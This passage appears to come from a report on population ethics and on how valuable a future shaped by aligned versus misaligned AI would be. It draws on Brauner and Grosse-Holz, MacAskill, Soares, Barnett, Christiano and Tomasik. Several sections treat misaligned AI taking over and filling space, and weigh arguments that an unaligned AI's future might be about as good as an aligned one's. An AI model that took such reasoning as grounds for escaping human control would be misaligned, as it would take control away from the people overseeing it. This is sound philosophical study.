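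Valuing achievement can also make a mediocre future look worse. The philosopher Thomas Hurka contrasts a world of only intense, mindless pleasure, which is not very good, with a world of only intense pain, which is terrible. Pain alone is enough to make a future bad, but a future can fall short of good in many ways if being good requires friendship, knowledge and freedom as well as pleasure.

### Whether average views escape the question

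On the average view, the value of a world is the average welfare of everyone in it. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that this view and many others behave like additive ones when there is a large enough background population, meaning people and animals whose numbers and welfare stay the same whatever we choose. Without a background population, creating more people can matter much less on the average view. For example, if ten billion people have a welfare of 1, raising them all to 2 is better than creating any number of new people at 1.5, even astronomically many.

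The reason is simple for averages. Let the background contain *Z* individuals with an average welfare of *c*, and add *n* people with a welfare of *x*. The average changes by

*n*(*x* − *c*)/(*Z* + *n*)

If *Z* is much larger than *n*, the denominator hardly changes as *n* grows, so the gain is almost exactly proportional to *n*(*x* − *c*), as in a critical-level view with the level set at *c*. In the same way, many egalitarian views come to resemble prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for the worse off.

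The real background population is probably large. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the last 500 million years. The universe also seems to be at least a hundred times larger than the part we can reach, so if civilisations are common, at least 99% of them are beyond our influence.

They work out what this means for preventing extinction, assuming that 10¹⁷ future people would be twice as well off as people today, that the background population's average welfare is zero and that the risk of catastrophe is 50%. With no background population, someone who holds the average view should want the present generation to give up about 2% of its welfare to cut the risk by one percentage point. With a background population of 10¹³, which counts only past mammals and adjusts for their smaller brains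 and shorter lives, giving up 0.4% is worthwhile to cut the risk by one in a million. With a background population of 10²⁰, giving up 2% is worthwhile to cut the risk by one in a billion.

So the long-run future still matters on the average view, but the sign of *G* depends on the welfare of the background population. If the background is mostly wild animals, *c* may be slightly below zero, and a settled future with ordinary happy lives is good. If the background is mostly advanced civilisations whose members have a welfare of 5, a future from Earth with a welfare of 4 makes the universe worse. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

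A defender of the average view could count only those who live in the part of the universe our choices can affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that it is hard to see why an act that makes this part better but the whole worse should count as an improvement. They also show that two people with the same restricted theory and the same information can work against each other because they live at different times and so count different populations. Their theorems do not cover strict person-affecting views or the asymmetry, so they neither support nor undermine either one.

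### When no single view seems certain

It would be strange to be sure of any of these views. Greaves and Ord prefer to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. They multiply an option's value under each theory by the probability that the theory is true, then add up the results. They object to acting only on the most likely theory because someone who gives their favourite theory a 10% chance might then choose an option that they are 90% sure is much worse. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) sets out a general version of their approach.

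This method gives the most influence to the theory on which the most is at stake. Thomas, in *The Multiverse and the Veil*, supposes that we can cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion and that 10²⁰ people would live if we avoided it. On the total view, this cut could be worth ten times the well-being of everyone alive today. Greaves and Ord give a case in which settling 100,000 planets lowers the present population's quality of life by 10% for a century. In their example, the total view favours settlement 100 million times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it. The method therefore implies that even someone who accepts the person-affecting view should want to settle the planets if they give the total view a chance of just over one in 100 million. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who take such results as a reason to reject the method.

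They compared the total view with rival views whose objections to settlement have a limit. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, points out that asymmetric views have no such limit, because suffering also grows with the population. Suppose someone expects 20 units of happiness per unit of suffering, and gives the total view a 90% chance of being right and a 10% chance to a view on which suffering matters 1,000 times as much as happiness. The expected value per unit of suffering is 0.9 × (20 − 1) + 0.1 × (20 − 1,000) = −80.9, which is negative because of a view this person thinks is probably false.

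That result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In the calculation, both theories gave happiness the same value but gave suffering different values. We could instead give suffering the same value in both, with the suffering-focused view valuing happiness a thousandth as much as the other view does. The expected value is then 0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × (0.02 − 1), or about +17. It is now positive instead of negative, although the probabilities, the facts and the ratio of 1,000 to 1 haven't changed. Some philosophers think that nothing could make one scale correct, and therefore that nobody can take expectations across theories.

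A lexical view, such as one on which a single tortured life outweighs any amount of happiness, is even harder to include, because the slightest credence in it could determine the whole decision. MacAskill and colleagues discuss this as the problem of fanaticism. One way to prevent it is to rescale the theories, for instance by making the gap between the best and worst available options the same size for each. In a choice between settling space and leaving it empty, the theory with 90% credence then outweighs the theory with 10% credence by 0.9 to 0.1. But the result would be the same if settlement were the worst possible event according to the 10% theory.

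## How good a future under human direction would be

This report has so far used an invented number for *G*, the value an aligned AI from Earth would produce. Estimating *G* requires predicting what people, or whatever people turn into, will want, and what will happen to everyone else while they get it. Nobody can measure this, but a few writers have tried to work out whether *G* is positive and how large it might be.

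### Extrapolating from life on Earth

Brauner and Grosse-Holz began with the simplest method, which is to suppose that settled planets would resemble Earth, with humans, farmed animals and wild animals. They judged that the average human life is probably good. In nearly every country, more than half of people say they are happy, and Americans who rated their happiness from moment to moment gave an average of 65 out of 100. But people may call a life worthwhile for reasons largely unrelated to how it feels, and the misery of the worst off could outweigh the milder happiness of the majority. Farmed animals probably have bad lives on average, since 93% of them live on factory farms. Wild animals are harder to judge. Most belong to small species that produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which die early and often painfully.

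For every human there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, some 10,000 wild vertebrates, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. The result therefore depends heavily on how much an insect counts and how many of them settlers would take along. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the number of animals per human to fall, because wild habitats are shrinking and animal farming may end. They admit that the move away from animal farming has hardly begun, since meat consumption per person has risen for over 50 years.

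A simplified example shows why the sign of their model's result depends on whether beings count by their number of neurons or by its square root. A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and a small insect's has about 10⁵, so one human counts as much as a million insects by neuron count but only a thousand by the square root. Suppose settlers bring 100,000 insects per person, each person's life is worth +1, and each insect's life is worth −0.5 multiplied by the insect's weight relative to a human. The insects then subtract 0.05 per person by neuron count and 50 by the square root. With 100 million insects per person, the lowest estimate for Earth today, they would subtract 50 even by neuron count. So even by neuron count, the total in this example is positive only if settlers leave most of the insects behind.

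Brauner and Grosse-Holz don't trust the method much. They have little confidence in several inputs, including the welfare of humans and insects and the chance that people will eventually improve wild animals' lives, and changing these could reverse the sign of the result again. The model also leaves out digital minds, although a civilisation that can cross interstellar space will probably be very different from ours. And it extrapolates from 200 years of industrial history to hundreds of millions of years. Someone making the same kind of forecast in the distant past might have ignored animals and not known there was a universe to settle.

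### What future agents would want

Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more weight on an argument about preferences. Some future agents might want what we would want after long reflection, and others might value whatever we find terrible. But the space of possible goals is vast, so a goal that differs from ours is much more likely to concern something we are neutral about. They call such goals orthogonal to ours. For example, an AI that wants only paperclips is neutral about happy lives, as we are about paperclips.

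If this is right, most of future agents' deliberate efforts to affect things we care about will improve them. Most people would rather others were happy if they had to give up nothing for it, although sadism and revenge exist. Societies also ban many ways of hurting people but hardly any ways of helping them. If 5% of a population wanted to torment some group and the other 95% objected, laws would probably stop the 5% from doing so as much as they wanted.

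The other half of the argument is that deliberately creating happiness produces more of it than leaving it to arise as a side effect. A mind built to do a job uses most of its resources on the job, whereas someone who wants to create happiness could build minds just for that. Even in humans, the brain uses only about 20% of the body's energy, conscious experience uses a fraction of that, and the most intense experiences use a smaller fraction still.

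We can write the argument as a sum. Let *a* be the share of resources that people spend on creating good lives, and *b* the share they spend on creating bad ones. A unit of resources spent in these ways produces *v* of value or *d* of disvalue. Everything else people do has side effects worth *s* per unit, which may be negative. The value of a unit of resources is then

*G* = *av* − *bd* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*s*

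Suppose people spend 1% of resources on creating happiness and a fortieth as much on creating suffering. (The ratio of 40 to 1 is a guess from elsewhere in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's article, and the other numbers are invented.) If *v* and *d* are both 1,000 and *s* is −1, *G* is 10 − 0.25 − 0.99, or about 8.8. If side effects are ten times as bad, *G* is slightly negative. For someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight as happiness, *G* is about −2.4 even with the original numbers.

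Brauner and Grosse-Holz concluded that the expected value is positive on most views that judge outcomes by well-being, though not on an overwhelming majority of them. They claim that the good futures would contain more value than the bad ones would contain disvalue, not that most futures would be good. Their estimate covers everything that might spread from Earth, including AI that has escaped human control, so it averages over *G* and *M*. If aligned AI is the better of the two, *G* should be higher than their estimate.

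### Minds that cannot defend themselves

The largest uncertainty in the sum may be *s*, the value of side effects. Most of the minds in a settled galaxy might be what Brauner and Grosse-Holz call sentient "tools". These could be robots that do the work, simulated people in experiments or games, or insects that settlers release to make a planet more like Earth. If their owners don't care about them, these beings get whatever welfare happens to come with their design.

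That default could be bad for evolved animals. One serious injury can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal can improve them as much, so evolution may have made pain stronger than pleasure. Pleasures also fade, because an animal that never tired of eating would neglect everything else. Designers of digital minds wouldn't have to copy any of this. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think designers could remove most suffering and still keep most of the productivity, so even a little concern for these minds might be enough for them to do so.

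Factory farming suggests that even a little concern can be rare. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, an essay for the Sentience Institute, lists it as evidence on both sides. Farmers and shoppers don't set out to make animals suffer, so it may show that people do great harm only by accident. But people could end it and choose not to, so in another sense they intend it. The difference would hardly matter to a digital worker, whose welfare would depend on whether its owners would give up anything to improve its life, and the record with farmed animals is poor.

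Anthis also asks whether the beings who can suffer will have the power to protect themselves. They might, if builders leave the capacity to suffer out of tools because it is useless there. Otherwise, many of them may be small, strange minds with nothing to offer in a negotiation. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) points out that past victims of discrimination won rights partly by protesting and striking. Chickens can't protest or strike, and engineers could design digital servants that never complain.

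Settlers might also spread wildlife, and its suffering, to other planets. Even a one-in-a-million chance of filling a million planets with wildlife adds, in expectation, as many wild animals as live on Earth. This is a good reply to people who want humanity to survive so that it can relieve the suffering of Earth's wild animals. But it has little effect on the sign of *G*, because a million planets is a tiny part of what an AI from Earth could settle. Wildlife would matter much more if settlers gave it a fixed share of every galaxy or simulated it on a similar scale.

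Conservationists don't want animals to suffer, but preserving nature is a separate goal from reducing suffering, and people with these two goals can favor opposite policies on whether to preserve a habitat. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think they would have more room to compromise than people with truly opposite values. For instance, settlers could keep an ecosystem but alter its animals so that they suffer less.

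### Whether good intentions would keep control

Optimists can point to historical declines in violence, oppression, disease and poverty, which Anthis counts among the main arguments for a good future. People's stated values have also improved, which may be a better sign for the long run than material gains. But much of this progress also benefited those who allowed it, as when human rights enlarged the workforce. The progress has mostly helped humans, who may be a small minority of future minds, and it hasn't clearly made them happier. In the General Social Survey, Americans reported about as much happiness in the years before the Covid-19 pandemic as in 1972.

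Competition might erode good values. Altruism probably evolved because helping a neighbour in a small tribe often helped spread one's own genes. Agents that plan carefully could cooperate only when it benefits them, and might outcompete those that value helping others in itself. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply with an argument by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that selection will favour patience instead of selfishness. An altruist who cares about the distant future has good reason to survive and gather resources first. Carl Shulman, another researcher, adds that altruists would be only slightly slower at settling space than agents who care only about expansion. Brian Tomasik is less hopeful, because humane values have only mild control over the world even now.

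Patience can also serve bad ends. A dictator who expected to live for a million years would have reason to plan that far ahead. MacAskill notes that patient people might save for themselves or for a misguided ideology as easily as for the general good. And if a few people decide how to divide up space soon after advanced AI arrives, there won't be time for selection to favour patient people.

Great wealth might help more. Most people soon run out of things to buy for themselves, so someone a billion times richer than we are might give nearly all of it away. MacAskill tests this against today's billionaires, who own about $16 trillion. At a return of 5%, that would earn $800 billion a year, and they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of those earnings. Some selfish wishes also have no natural limit, such as wanting more galaxies than a rival has. Still, 6% is six times the share of resources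 that went to creating happiness in the example above, where *G* was clearly positive. This comparison is too generous, because few donors today aim to create as much happiness as possible.

### Why a good future could still fall far short

*Better Futures* is mainly about how much of the possible value a surviving civilisation would achieve. MacAskill gives extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means better than 99.99% of the ways things could go. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

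On this scale, a wonderful future can score very low. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Someone who measures value by total well-being would consider this future worth almost nothing compared with what is possible. Settlers could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

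A civilisation that settled every galaxy could still miss out on most of the value it could have created. Suppose it filled them with blissful machines. If a good life also needs knowledge and friendship, nearly everything of value would be missing. But if only pleasure matters, filling the galaxies with rich and varied human lives would use up resources that could have supported far more pleasure. The civilisation could make similar mistakes about how many people to create, how long they should live and what rights to give digital minds.

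MacAskill and Moorhouse model the value of the future as a product of separate factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so with five factors the average future is worth 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Only one future in a thousand is worth 0.48 or more, and the average future is about 6.5% as good as a future at that threshold. With 20 factors, the average value falls to about one millionth.

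One flourishing galaxy might already be nearly as good as billions of them. If value levels off like this, scale matters less, but small amounts of suffering can matter more. Suppose happy people around a single star achieve half of all possible goodness, and misery around a single star is equally bad. If we apply the limit to the good and the bad separately, one miserable star among 10²² happy ones removes half the value. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this problem, but then a tiny change in the balance could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly perfect one.

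A narrow target is easier to hit if people aim at it. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would end up aiming at the same target, even with superintelligent advisers. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people won't want to act on them. If there are no such truths, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently.

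They see more hope in trade. People who want a common-sense utopia might be content with the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to people who want as many happy lives as possible. Both groups would then get almost everything they want. Trade works much less well between two groups that each want every galaxy for a different purpose. It also works only if people with good values have some power to begin with, so a small group that seized control could prevent it.

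MacAskill once thought that a surviving civilisation would achieve less than 1% of what it could. These arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5 to 10%. The figure isn't quite an estimate of *G*, because it includes some futures in which AI has taken over but still does some good. If *G* is that low, even slight harm from a misaligned AI greatly raises the chance of alignment needed for spreading AI to break even. Suppose a region would otherwise stay empty, and a misaligned AI would do harm there worth 1% of the best feasible future. Spreading AI there would break even at about a 1% chance of alignment if an aligned AI would achieve the best feasible future, but at about 9% if it would achieve only a tenth of that.

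People could live interesting, happy lives even in a future that scores low. A reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, from April 2026, warns against picturing such a future as barren. Even our own world without any harm or pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

### Futures worse than nothing

The model multiplies factors between 0 and 1, so it can never give a future a negative value. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls the model "a major mistake" for this reason, since it is easy to imagine futures worse than extinction. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix this, because two of them would multiply to give a positive value. Subtracting suffering separately would make more sense. With five factors, the average future has only 0.03 units of good, so 0.04 units of suffering would make it worse than nothing.

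Critics of optimism about the future make a related argument, which Anthis calls the complexity asymmetry. Suffering is enough to make a future bad, but great value may require several things at once, as in Hurka's contrast between pleasure and pain. Value may therefore also take more resources to produce. Suppose people devote 40 times as many resources to creating good lives as others devote to creating bad ones. If a unit of good takes more than 40 times the resources of a unit of bad, the bad will still outweigh the good. The argument has less force for someone who thinks pleasure is the only good, because pleasure may be as simple as pain. Nobody knows how the resources required compare, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz leave the question open.

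Outside the simple model, MacAskill allows for negative futures. He treats the risk of vast suffering as part of the problem of making the future better rather than the problem of surviving. For his main comparison, he assumes that the average surviving future is better than extinction. He roughly estimates that suffering should count 4 to 10 times as much as happiness, but he expects people to miss opportunities for good far more often than they create something bad.

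Threats might be an exception. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover hands over some resources. Most threats would probably work without anyone carrying them out, but some might not. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if carried-out threats used 1% of all resources, they would reduce the value of the future by only two percentage points when bad things count as much as good ones. If bad things counted 100 times as much, the future would be worse than nothing. A lower weight would be enough if the rest of the future were mediocre. At a weight of 10, the threats would do 10 units of harm, and if the other 99% of resources achieved only a tenth of their potential, they would produce 9.9 units of good, slightly less than the harm.

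The futures we save by preventing a catastrophe may also be worse than the average future. MacAskill imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best feasible one. A badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average future is worth 10%, but someone who actually prevents a catastrophe is 95% likely to live in a badly run world, so the futures they save are worth only 1.9% on average. If we instead value the badly run future at −2%, the average future is still worth 8.5%, but the futures saved are worth about −1% on average. MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote that preventing a catastrophe could be bad for this reason even if the future is good on average.

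Anthis listed six arguments for expecting a good future, six against and eleven that could favour either side, then scored each one and combined the scores by several methods. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% of the time and weakly positive 30% of the time. It was almost never highly positive. These percentages are how often his methods gave each result, not the probabilities of good and bad futures, and he warns readers not to trust them much. Scores like these can mislead if they reflect how convincing an argument is but not how much is at stake. For example, if there is a 99% chance of a bad future and a 1% chance of one that is 1,000 times as good as the bad one is bad, the expected value is positive even though most of the evidence points to a bad outcome.

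### Relieving suffering that already exists

People who care only about preventing suffering see no value in filling distant galaxies with happy lives, but they might value a civilisation that went out and helped. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guessed there was a 20% chance that, if we knew more, we would find the universe already full of beings or things we care about. These might be sentient aliens or something in fundamental physics. If so, they supposed, altruists would spend a quarter of their resources on reducing what is bad there. The expected share of altruistic resources spent this way is therefore 5%.

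Brauner and Grosse-Holz guessed that future agents would spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on deliberately doing harm. A twentieth of the altruistic spending would go to relieving suffering, which is twice the amount spent on harm. If relieving suffering costs as much as causing it, future agents would relieve twice as much as they deliberately cause. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this an upper bound, because there might not be enough suffering within reach to use up all the money.

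The answer depends on the ratio of 40 to 1. At 20 to 1, relief and harm are equal, and at 10 to 1, agents cause twice as much suffering as they relieve. The lowest ratio might be more realistic if values that favour creating more life tend to spread furthest. People with such values could try to help an alien world and fill it with more beings who suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest comparing what people now spend on helping others with what they spend on harming them, but military budgets are hard to classify as either.

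Even the ratio of 40 to 1 may be too low, because the estimate counts only the suffering that agents create on purpose. It leaves out everyone who suffers as a side effect, such as digital workers and wild animals on new planets. Suppose that for every unit of resources spent on deliberate harm, people spend 1,000 units on projects meant neither to help nor to hurt anyone. If each of those 1,000 units causes a thousandth as much suffering as a unit of deliberate harm, the total harm doubles, and the relief only cancels it out.

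## What a misaligned AI would do with the same resources

"Misaligned AI" covers a wide range of systems. One might turn galaxies into a pattern of molecules that feels nothing, another might fill them with minds that enjoy their lives, and a third might run painful experiments on a vast scale. *M* is the average value that all such systems would produce, weighted by how likely each one is.

A rare kind of misaligned AI can therefore determine whether *M* is positive or negative. Suppose 90% of misaligned AIs would produce nothing of value, 9% would do a quarter as much good as an aligned AI, and 1% would do ten times as much harm as an aligned AI would do good. If *G* is 1, *M* is 0.09 × 0.25 − 0.01 × 10, or about −0.08.

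### An AI that wants something worthless

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued in 2022 that *M* is close to zero. He ranked four kinds of agent, from best to worst, by what they would do with the reachable universe: an aligned superintelligence, humans who somehow never built one, an alien species, and a misaligned AI. He guessed that the value falls by a large factor at each step. He expected a misaligned AI, by default, to fill space with something like tiny molecular shapes, with nobody to experience anything.

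Soares bases this on where goals come from. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants over many generations, mostly in groups that depended on cooperation, and concern for others was one of the by-products. Aliens may have gone through something similar, so their values might overlap with ours. An AI's goals are by-products of training it to do well at tasks that seem to require intelligence, and Soares sees little reason for them to include anything we care about. He doubts that rewarding AIs for multiplying, as evolution rewarded animals, would help, because AIs are built so differently from brains.

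Soares also suspects that a superintelligence would feel nothing. He imagines a time machine that takes random actions and then rewinds the universe unless the universe ends up full of paperclips. Anyone watching would see the machine build factories and defend them against attack, although it never plans, learns or feels. The example shows that something can steer the future without experiencing anything. But nobody can build such a machine, and the AIs people can build might work more like brains. Soares gave a 90% probability that fewer than one in a hundred unrelated superintelligent AIs would be conscious, though he called his numbers rough and unstable.

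If he is right about both goals and feelings, *M* is about zero on most of the moral standards discussed earlier. Zero is an excellent result for someone who cares only about preventing suffering, but a loss for anyone who expects other civilisations to use the space well.

### An AI whose future has some value

Matthew Barnett disagrees with Soares on both points. His *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) argues that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to prefer an aligned AI's future to a misaligned one's. Developers train AIs on huge amounts of human writing, so even an AI that doesn't share our preferences will probably have learned human ideas about what is worth wanting. Its goals could look arbitrary and still matter to it. An AI might get the same satisfaction from making a paperclip that a person can get from owning a luxury watch. On a view that values satisfied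 preferences rather than pleasant experiences, the AI might not need to be conscious for its satisfied preferences to count.

Barnett also doubts that consciousness is rare. Many people think octopuses are conscious, yet our last common ancestor with them was a primitive animal that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in both lines, it may arise fairly easily in complex minds.

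The other half of Barnett's argument lowers *G*. Few people are total utilitarians, and apart from having children, most don't strongly want to add conscious beings to the universe. When people create conscious beings on a large scale, they usually want to use them, as with farm animals. Barnett expects an aligned AI to spend most of its resources on goods for the people alive when it takes charge. Whether its workers could feel would then depend on which designs were cheapest, and those would probably be the same for a misaligned AI. He still thinks alignment is good for people alive today, because an AI that shared their preferences would try to keep them alive.

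If *G* and *M* are about equal, the chance of alignment hardly affects the value of spreading. Whether that value is positive or negative depends instead on the comparison with other civilisations. Suppose *G* and *M* are both 0.5, another civilisation would also produce 0.5, and the replacement share is 0.84. The gain from Earth's AI spreading is then 0.5 − (0.84 × 0.5) = 0.08, however likely it is to be aligned.

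One commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replied that most future beings will not owe their existence to economic production. Brauner and Grosse-Holz made a similar point about deliberately created happiness. In the earlier example for *G*, that happiness added 10 units of value and side effects subtracted about 1. An AI that had the same side effects but did not deliberately create happiness would score about −1, compared with 8.8 for people. Barnett's conclusion therefore holds only if misaligned AIs would devote roughly as many resources to good lives as people would, or if people would devote almost none. The commenter conceded that none of these considerations makes a clear and strong case against unaligned AI.

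### Choosing a successor

Paul Christiano took a position between these two in 2018. He guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would make up for about 25% of the expected value lost by building it, but he thought further reflection could move the figure to zero or above 90%. If an aligned AI is worth 1, this implies an *M* of about 0.25. A misaligned AI would then be better than leaving space empty, but worse than leaving it to others who would take most of it and use it half as well as an aligned AI.

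Christiano distrusts the idea that we should be happy with whatever our AI descendants choose to do. People who find this idea attractive tend to compare AIs to children. He thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to companies, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. He also distinguishes between an AI that can be harmed and one whose goals are good to fulfil. A conscious AI that wants to make paperclips might deserve kind treatment without deserving control of a galaxy. People could easily confuse the two, especially once companies can design AIs to seem sympathetic.

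He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned AI's future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the successor's future has to be worth at least 0.9. This threshold is higher if other civilisations would take the space after we died out. When *O* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.84, extinction is worth 0.42, so the gamble is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.42, or about 0.94.

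Christiano imagined simulating evolution until a civilisation appeared, as an example of a successor that might pass. The simulators would test whether its members would hand over control to others in the same way, and give them the real world only if they would. If every civilisation followed this policy, kind ones would in effect swap worlds instead of each risking extinction. Christiano called the plan implausible and the argument for it crazy. One reader objected that predicting what an alien society would do with real power may be as hard as aligning an AI. Another thought that a civilisation we would be glad to hand the universe to is already aligned with us in the sense that matters. Even if the plan worked, we would learn little about *M* from it, because companies don't produce AIs by evolving societies and testing them for kindness.

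The value of AI successors has also become a political issue. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) claims that a large fraction of people involved in AI development lean towards utilitarianism, and warns that they might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. If that is true, a developer's guess about *M* could affect how much risk the company takes. The essay also objects that these people's beliefs are far from representative of the public's. That is a good reason not to let them decide for everyone, but it doesn't tell us how good or bad a future run by AI would be.

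### Whether AI systems can feel

Much of the disagreement between Soares and Barnett depends on whether AI minds would be conscious. Researchers have no generally accepted test for consciousness in AI, and the leading theories give different answers. According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious when it makes information available to many of its specialised processes at once. Barnett thinks advanced AIs would quite probably do this. Soares thinks that human consciousness depends on a peculiar shortcut in how our brains work, and that an AI would be unlikely to share it.

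Some philosophers also question whether consciousness is what matters. In notes for an interview recorded in December 2025, Qureshi and Wiblin say we could be badly mistaken about what it would take for an AI to matter morally. Being a rational agent might be enough. But rational agents need justified beliefs, and if only conscious experience can justify beliefs, an unconscious AI could not be a rational agent, however clever it seemed.

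*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that if we create AIs that merit moral consideration, it would be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and losing control of them. For instance, a company might confine an AI and rewrite its preferences to make it safe, which would be a serious wrong if done to a person. Aligned AIs might be among those mistreated, so evidence that AIs can feel would change *G* as well as *M*.

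For someone who values only experiences, doubt about whether an AI's minds are conscious moves *M* closer to zero without changing its sign. If those minds have a 10% chance of being able to feel, the expected happiness and the expected suffering are both a tenth of what they would be if the minds were certain to feel.

### Minds that suffer as a by-product

An AI with no interest in minds could still create many of them. A paperclip maximiser would have to mine planets and design machines, and it would have reason to learn physics. In his 2011 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik argued that an AI capable of taking over the world would be intelligent enough to do science, and that the minds it used as workers or in experiments might suffer. They would suffer only if the AI created them, they could feel, their lives were bad by default, and nobody stepped in to improve those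 lives.

An AI spreading through space would probably need workers such as digital scientists, digital engineers, and robots that can handle unfamiliar planets. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik suggests that most of this intelligence might be temporary. Once a paperclip factory is running, simple machines could repeat the same steps with a few intelligent supervisors. Very small-scale manufacturing might not require factories at all. There would be more minds if the AI valued something that needs constant computation, since a finished paperclip needs none.

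The workers might feel something if they avoid danger roughly as animals do. Some researchers think emotions are so useful for making quick decisions that robots would need an equivalent. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that a superintelligence might do better without consciousness. In humans, consciousness is associated with new tasks that demand attention, whereas an experienced driver on a familiar road hardly needs it. An AI that had already mastered everything would meet few new tasks. Tomasik finds this plausible for routine production but less so for research.

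Sotala and Gloor (2017) reason that pain evolved to guide behaviour, so it may be the simplest way to do that, and an AI might build it into its workers for the same reason. A worker that freezes in terror is less useful, so the AI might switch fear off whenever it interfered with the job. But a worker that didn't mind being destroyed could still be distressed at failing its task. Sotala and Gloor also point out that the conditions that gave humans empathy may not apply to an AI with no rivals and no need to cooperate, in which case it would remove suffering only if doing so improved the work.

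We can combine these conditions using invented numbers. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the AI creates many worker minds, a 40% chance that they can feel, a 60% chance that their lives are bad, and an 80% chance that nobody improves them, each given the ones before it. The chance that all four hold is about 17%. If the workers use 1% of the AI's resources, and each unit of resources spent on them does ten times as much harm as an aligned AI would do good with it, they lower *M* by about 0.017, or by 0.17 for someone who gives suffering ten times the weight.

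Scientific simulations could lead to suffering more directly. An AI might simulate the evolution of life on many planets to learn what aliens it could meet. There may be no shortcut for predicting systems as complex as brains and ecosystems, in which case it would have to run many detailed simulations. But a computer that simulated every atom of a planet would probably have to be bigger than the planet, so the AI would use coarser models, and perhaps simulate only the animals closely. A model that copies how a rabbit's brain works might contain something that feels, unlike a model that only tracks how many rabbits and foxes there are.

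If the simulated animals can feel, their lives are likely to be bad in the same ways as those of real wild animals, because the simulations are meant to show what evolution does and removing pain could spoil the results. Human scientists sometimes accept a less accurate experiment to spare animals pain, but an AI that doesn't care about pain would have no reason to. It is much less clear how many simulations the AI would run. It might learn most of what it needed from a few planets' worth of computing, or it might keep finding new questions for billions of years.

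Conflict could also create suffering minds. Programs that play strategy games often choose a move by simulating how the game might continue. Tomasik worries that an AI facing a powerful rival might similarly simulate huge numbers of wars, with fighters detailed enough to suffer. This case is weaker than the one about scientific simulation, because a strategist can often predict a battle without modelling each soldier's mind. But if the fighters did have feelings, their fear and injuries would be part of what the AI was trying to predict. Neither side would have a reason to spare its own simulated soldiers, and outsiders might never know they existed.

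### Whether people would cause more suffering

These mechanisms make *M* negative on many suffering-focused views, but *G* may be negative on those views too. Tomasik compared a rogue AI with what he called a human-inspired AI by listing made-up estimates of the suffering each would cause. The table groups some of his estimates and adds them up.

| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
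| Workers and internal processes that suffer | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | no estimate |
| Wildlife, real and simulated | no estimate | −3.2 |
| Simulations that people want for their own sake | no estimate | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | no estimate | −15 |
| Unknown physics that lets the AI enlarge the universe | −100 | −70 |
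| Unknown ways to reduce suffering | no estimate | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

By Tomasik's numbers, the rogue AI would cause slightly less suffering than people would. Empathy would make people's experiments less cruel, but people are also far more likely to want worlds full of conscious beings. Tomasik doesn't expect most of those worlds to contain intense suffering, but he gives them a large negative number because there might be so many that even a small share of horrific ones would matter. For example, people might run violent games whose characters can feel, or simulate a party without noticing that spiders on the ceiling are eating insects.

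A small change in one estimate could reverse the ranking. If the simulations that people want were worth −80 instead of −100, the human-inspired AI would come out slightly ahead. If the rogue AI wanted to eliminate something, such as cancer, it might prefer a smaller universe to a larger one. Tomasik thinks the −100 for unknown physics could then become about +50, which would bring the rogue AI's total to −60. He says the analysis has "huge error bars" and that something he hasn't listed could outweigh everything in it.

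The totals also leave out happiness. The simulated worlds that count for −100 might contain many times as much joy as suffering, so a total utilitarian could accept every number in the table and still think *G* is high and *M* is close to zero. Someone who counts only suffering would find little difference between the two AIs. They would care less about the chance of alignment than about whether anything spreads from Earth, and who would take the space if nothing did.

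### When an AI is almost aligned

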